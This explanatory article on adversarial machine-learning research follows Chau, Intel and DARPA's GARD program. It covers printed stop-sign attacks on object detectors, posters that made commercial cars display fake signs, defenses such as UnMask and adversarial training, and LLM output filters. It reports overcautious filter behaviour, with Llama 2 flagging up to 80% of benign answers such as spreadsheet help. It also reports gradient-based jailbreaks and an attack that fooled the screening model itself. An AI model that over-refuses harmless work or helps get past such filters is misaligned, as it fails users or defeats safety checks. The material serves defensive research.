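The detector missed the signs entirely more often than it labeled them as the chosen object. Even the person sign, the most successful of the targeted signs indoors, was labeled a person in only 47% of the frames, probably because the attack lowered the score for "stop sign" without always raising the score for "person" above the cutoff. A missed sign is a partial failure for a targeted attack, but it may be more dangerous on the road than a sign mistaken for a person, which would give the car a reason to brake.

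The real sign shows that distance and lighting weren't the cause. Printing alone is an unlikely cause too, because indoors the detector recognized some of the printed low-confidence signs with up to 99% confidence. But neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so the 1,217 frames amount to three slow drives and are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other roads or in other weather.

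### What the attacker needed

Chen and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who could compute gradients through the detector. To test whether the signs also fooled detectors they had not been designed against, the team ran the indoor photographs of the high-confidence signs through seven other detectors trained on MS-COCO. The untargeted sign hardly transferred. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh in 12. The team concluded that transfer was poor overall, but the person sign did work against some detectors. Three found a stop sign in only one, two and four of the photographs, while the other four found one in at least 11, so an attacker who did not know which detector a car used could not rely on the sign.

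The patterns are also easy to see, though the team thought a person would probably still recognize a stop sign. One version of the sports-ball sign looks as if a ball were painted in its upper right corner, so the detector's answer is somewhat reasonable. The team did not test a vehicle's own system, and they pointed out that real vehicles probably don't use an off-the-shelf detector, since a car has little need to recognize sports balls.

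*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, points out that an attacker could more easily disable a stop sign by putting a bag over it or knocking it over. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind and some intersections lack one they should have. This is a strong objection to treating the printed stop sign as a realistic threat, although it has the advantage that drivers can still read it and may not report it.

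In *Talk Proposal* (2019), Cornelius, Martin and colleagues conceded that easier methods of attack exist but warned against underestimating attackers. The same four researchers had written ShapeShifter, and they made the proposal before Intel and Georgia Tech joined GARD, a research program on deceiving AI run by the US defense agency DARPA. They had printed a ShapeShifter pattern on a T-shirt, and the detector labeled its wearer "bird" with 98% confidence. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the same pattern worked on a simulated pedestrian only from some camera positions. They found a possible defense in depth measurements, which contain no color. An ordinary detector recognized a stop sign from these alone, so an attacker would have to change the sign's shape as well. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022), by other researchers, reused the attack in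 CARLA, where a pattern on a simulated Tesla made a detector label the car "orange".

### Tests on commercial cars

Printed signs can fool production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the recognition model, consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. Such results seem to be the exception. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but they did not generalize, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

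One likely reason for the low rates is that many commercial cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work from the moment the camera could first recognize the sign until the car has passed it. The single "stop sign" frame in ShapeShifter's person video might be enough to make the attack fail.

Memory helps an attacker who wants the opposite, to make a car detect a sign that isn't there. The fake sign may need to work only briefly, because the car then remembers it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) demonstrated both kinds of attack, using posters and stickers to hide a stop sign and inconspicuous stickers that a detector mistook for one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator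 to make posters that resemble street art or advertisements. They computed the patterns on a public detector and drove cars from two leading brands past the posters, ten times per scenario. The cars displayed the fake sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children's crossing, in 97% of the passes. Only 21% of the people they surveyed took the images for real signs. This is much stronger evidence of a practical attack than ShapeShifter's, but the team judged success by the car's display and tested braking only in simulation.

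A wrong detection doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a full driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches that a detector often mistook for stop signs, yet in several cases the simulated car did not stop. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested three complete driving programs in CARLA and found that other components could override a fooled model. For example, two of the programs discard the model's steering if it points too far from the next GPS target. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked across programs, while attacks on steering had to get past such safeguards. A steering check would not help a car that had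 missed a stop sign.

The number of frames a car needs before it acts also matters. The simulated car in *AdROD* (2026) starts to brake after detecting a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Under that rule, none of ShapeShifter's three signs would have stopped the car in the parking lot. AdROD is a defense that compares several detectors to recover a sign under attack. One version first has to track the sign from frame to frame, so it didn't activate reliably at high speed, when the camera captured too few frames of the sign.

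## What did Chau and Intel work on after MLsploit?

Chau and Intel's next large project was part of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), DARPA's program to protect machine-learning models from deliberate attacks. In April 2020, Intel and Georgia Tech announced that they would lead one of the program's teams. DARPA also helped pay for two papers that Chau wrote with Intel researchers in 2023, one on image classifiers that resist attack and one on using a language model to screen answers for harm.

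### GARD and "common sense"

The project was to last four years. Intel was the prime contractor, with Jason Martin as its principal investigator. Chau led Georgia Tech's share, worth $1.3 million. In its announcement, Intel justified the work by saying that current defenses protect against attacks chosen in advance but remain vulnerable to others, a description that fits SHIELD well. GARD's aim was to find defenses that work against many kinds of attack.

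Chau told Georgia Tech's news service that he studies the weaknesses of models "to get into the mindset of the bad guy" and develop better defenses. ShapeShifter had shown that an attacker could make a detector miss objects. In response, he wanted to "inject common sense into the AI", so that a model would also check whether its detections were plausible.

The team planned to check for spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Spatial coherence concerns position. Chau gave the example of a detector that reports a crowd of people floating in the air and overlapping in odd ways. Temporal coherence concerns change over time, such as a stop sign that disappears from a video for a few frames and then comes back. Semantic coherence concerns an object's parts, so something labeled "bicycle" should have wheels.

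An attacker would have to pass all three checks at once, which should be harder than changing one label. But ordinary scenes can also fail the checks, such as when a passing truck hides a stop sign for a second or a child on a trampoline is in the air. Stricter checks will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, so a test has to measure both.

### UnMask, the check on parts

*UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested the semantic check. None of its four authors worked at Intel. Three, including Chau, were at Georgia Tech, and the fourth, Shang-Tse Chen, who was first author of *ShapeShifter*, had moved to National Taiwan University.

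UnMask runs two networks on the same image. An ordinary classifier names the object, and a second network, trained on 44 kinds of object parts, lists the parts it can find. UnMask then compares the parts it found, F, with the parts it would expect for that label, E:

s = (number of parts in both E and F) / (number of parts in E or F)

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a bicycle so that the classifier labels it "bird". The second network finds a wheel and a saddle, but a bird should have a beak, a wing and a tail. The lists share no parts, so s is 0 and UnMask raises an alarm. It then looks for the class whose parts best match those found. If the list for "bicycle" is wheel, saddle, handlebar and headlight, that class scores 2/4, or 0.5, and UnMask changes the label to "bicycle".

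In the test, UnMask detected up to 96.75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.66% of clean images. These figures come from favorable conditions, in which the classifier chose among only three classes, the classes shared few parts, and the attack was the weaker of two strengths. The accuracy of UnMask's corrected labels varied even more. They were right for up to 93% of images altered by PGD, but for only 61% to 74% when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. The unprotected classifiers labeled 15% to 24% of those images correctly.

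The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because attacks on a deployed system would be rare, whereas half the images in the detection test were adversarial. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, UnMask would flag about 97 attacks and 9,650 clean images out of every 100,000, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The parts network also processed at most four images per second on one graphics card, which is too slow for a moving car without more hardware.

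The attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not know that UnMask existed, so the parts network was never tested against noise designed to fool it. That network was a Mask R-CNN, an extension of the Faster R-CNN detector that ShapeShifter had fooled. Freitas and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to turn all of a bicycle's parts into a bird's while also changing the label. That is plausible, but they did not test it, even though the re-test of SHIELD a year earlier had shown how much an adaptive attacker can change the result.

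### The driving simulator and the end of GARD

Cornelius and colleagues, including Chau, had already suggested in 2019 moving tests of printed attacks into the CARLA simulator, because physical tests often took many rounds of computing, printing and filming a pattern. CARLA also lets researchers replay the same scene in different weather.

Intel continued this work without Georgia Tech. Five Intel researchers (including Cornelius and Martin) and two from the research organization MITRE wrote *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022), which presents a tool for collecting test images in CARLA. Many earlier tests pasted a pattern onto a finished image, where it had no shadows and looked out of place. The new tool puts the pattern on an object inside the scene, so the simulator lights and shades it like the rest of the scene.

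One demonstration used a defense that removes the background of a video, along with any adversarial patch on a wall. It worked while the camera stood still but failed when the camera shook slightly. The demonstration covered a single case and did not measure a failure rate, but it shows how a simulator can expose an assumption that would be expensive to test outdoors. Wong and colleagues have since recommended a standard public leaderboard for attacks on driving programs in CARLA, which would let researchers compare their results.

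The Intel–Georgia Tech team published its code for GARD in a shared repository, which holds the defenses the team submitted, the trained models' weights and a link to the CARLA tools. Intel also released the *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit*, a DARPA-funded library for building attacks out of interchangeable parts, but warns that it will not actively maintain the library.

The outputs that DARPA itself promotes came from other teams. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with four resources:

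- Armory, a platform for testing defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches
- a collection of practice defenses from Google

The toolbox began outside GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledged when it released the set. Armory lets researchers test a defense against known attacks and then change the scenario. MLsploit offered something similar, but Armory is for people who write code.

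According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's planned final year, and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". He gave no test results, so his remark does not show whether the coherence checks worked.

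### Training a network on attacks

SHIELD and UnMask add protection around a classifier. Adversarial training instead changes how the classifier learns, by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(x′, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x′ is an altered version of a training image, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. The maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss L the most. Training then adjusts θ to lower that loss. Because the weights keep changing, training requires new adversarial examples throughout. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient computations to every training step.

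In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues asked which network designs benefit most from this training. Three of the nine authors, Weilin Xu, Cornelius and Martin, worked at Intel. Earlier researchers, working mostly with the small images of CIFAR-10, had reached conflicting answers, so Peng's team ran its main experiments on ImageNet. The team arrived at four design rules.

Peng and colleagues redesigned ResNet-50 to be deeper and narrower. Networks like ResNet-50 work in stages. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is the number of channels, or separate feature maps, in each block. The team divided width by depth for every stage except the last and averaged the results. ResNet-50 scores (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3, or 32. The most robust networks in a random sample scored between 7.5 and 13.5. The redesigned version scores (36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) / 3, or about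 9.

Many newer networks first cut an image into separate square patches. Networks were more robust when their first stage was convolutional instead, sliding a window across the image so that neighboring views overlap. They were especially robust when they also waited longer before shrinking the image.

Peng and colleagues recommended adding **squeeze-and-excitation blocks**, which reduce each channel to its average and use the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. An earlier study had found that these blocks hurt robustness on CIFAR-10, but the team suspected that it had compressed the averages too much, by a factor of 16. They used a factor of 4, and in their own tests robustness fell as the factor rose.

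**The team used a smooth activation function.** An activation function determines how strongly a unit responds to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, turns every negative input into zero, so its slope jumps at zero. The team replaced it with SiLU, which curves gradually and gives training more useful gradients.

The table shows the results of making these changes to ResNet-50 one after another. The attack used ten steps of PGD, with pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255.

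| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| Deeper and narrower | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| New first stage | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The network grew only from 25.7 to 26.2 million parameters, so size does not explain the gain. The team trained each version three times, and the results varied by much less than the total improvement.

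Peng and colleagues ran the final tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. The black-box attack does not need gradients, so hiding them is not enough to score well. With pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, the new design raised the accuracy of ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50, from 39.78% to 46.26%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 67.06% to 71.88%.

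This protected the model much better than plain JPEG compression did against an adaptive attacker at the same limit. But the improved ResNet-101 still got more than half the images wrong, and PGD lowered its accuracy to 23.01% with changes of up to 8 out of 255. Its training also covered only small changes to pixels. Cornelius and colleagues had said in their 2019 proposal that it was unclear whether adversarial training could cope with large, visible patterns such as ShapeShifter's, and *Robust Principles* does not test this.

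On CIFAR-10, better design helped less when the training was already strong. It improved one large network from 65.02% to 66.33% when training used a million generated images, but only from 70.69% to 71.07% when it used 50 million. The 71.07% result was the best on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, when the paper appeared in 2023.

### A language model that checks answers

Similarly, users can word a harmful request so that a language model trained to refuse it answers anyway. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues proposed checking the model's answer before the user sees it. Two of the seven authors, Sebastian Szyller and Cornelius, were at Intel Labs.

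A second language model, or another instance of the first, reads the answer and labels it harmful or harmless. This filter needs no extra training and leaves the first model unchanged. Phute and colleagues tried it with GPT 3.5 and the smallest version of Llama 2. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each model and had both models judge them. They also compared asking the filter about harm before and after showing it the answer.

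| Filter | Who wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, question after | False alarms, question before | False alarms, question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 | GPT 3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT 3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think the question made it overcautious by priming it to expect harm. When the question came last, the model processed the whole answer before being told to look for harm. The researchers measured the difference but did not test this explanation. The improvement to 9% applies only to Llama 2's own answers. The model still flagged 38% of GPT 3.5's benign answers, which is too many for a useful chatbot.

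The team concluded that the filter reduced the success of attacks to "virtually 0", but the test was small and fairly easy. A filter that catches all 50 harmful answers could plausibly still miss about 6% of such answers in general. The researchers picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, which left out the borderline cases where a filter is most likely to fail. They also tried to reproduce the strongest attack then known, which uses gradients to find text that makes a model comply, but their version did not work. No attacker in the test tried to fool the filter itself.

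*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) filled two of these gaps. The team, at the National University of Singapore, got the gradient-based attack to work on 95.0% of 100 harmful requests to the model Vicuna-7B. The success rate fell to 0.0% when another model screened the requests. The screening models flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests.

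Brown and colleagues then attacked the screening model too. With Vicuna in both roles and the screener reading only the request, the attack success rate rose to 59%. With GPT-4 as a screener that read both the request and the answer, it was at most 10%. Screening still helped, but how much depended heavily on the screening model. Phute's filter reads only the answer, so an attacker can reach it only through the first model's output. Adaptive tests of image defenses in 2025 and 2026 have repeatedly shown them to be weaker than their original results suggested, so the 2023 figures for this filter may also overstate its strength.

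### The collaboration since 2023

The joint research appears to have ended. *Robust Principles* is the most recent conference paper with Intel co-authors on the publication list on Chau's website, as of January 2026. Neither Martin nor Cornelius co-wrote any of the conference papers listed for 2024 and 2025.

Chau has continued to work on AI safety with others. Two of his papers, from 2024 and 2025, are about fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further to adapt it to a new task and can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A 2025 survey he wrote with Wenke Lee and others is closer in subject to ShapeShifter. It covers attacks that use differentiable rendering, a way of drawing a 3D scene that lets an attacker compute how each change to an object would change the picture.

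Chau's student Mansi Phute, the first author of *LLM Self Defense*, spent the summer of 2026 at IBM. She told Georgia Tech (2026) that she had worked on securing the messages AI agents send each other. On his site, Chau describes his group's aim as building "scalable, interactive, and trustworthy tools" that help people understand data and machine-learning models. In March, Georgia Tech (2026) quoted him about an education project, his group's interactive website Transformer Explainer, which explains how language models work and had reached more than half a million learners.
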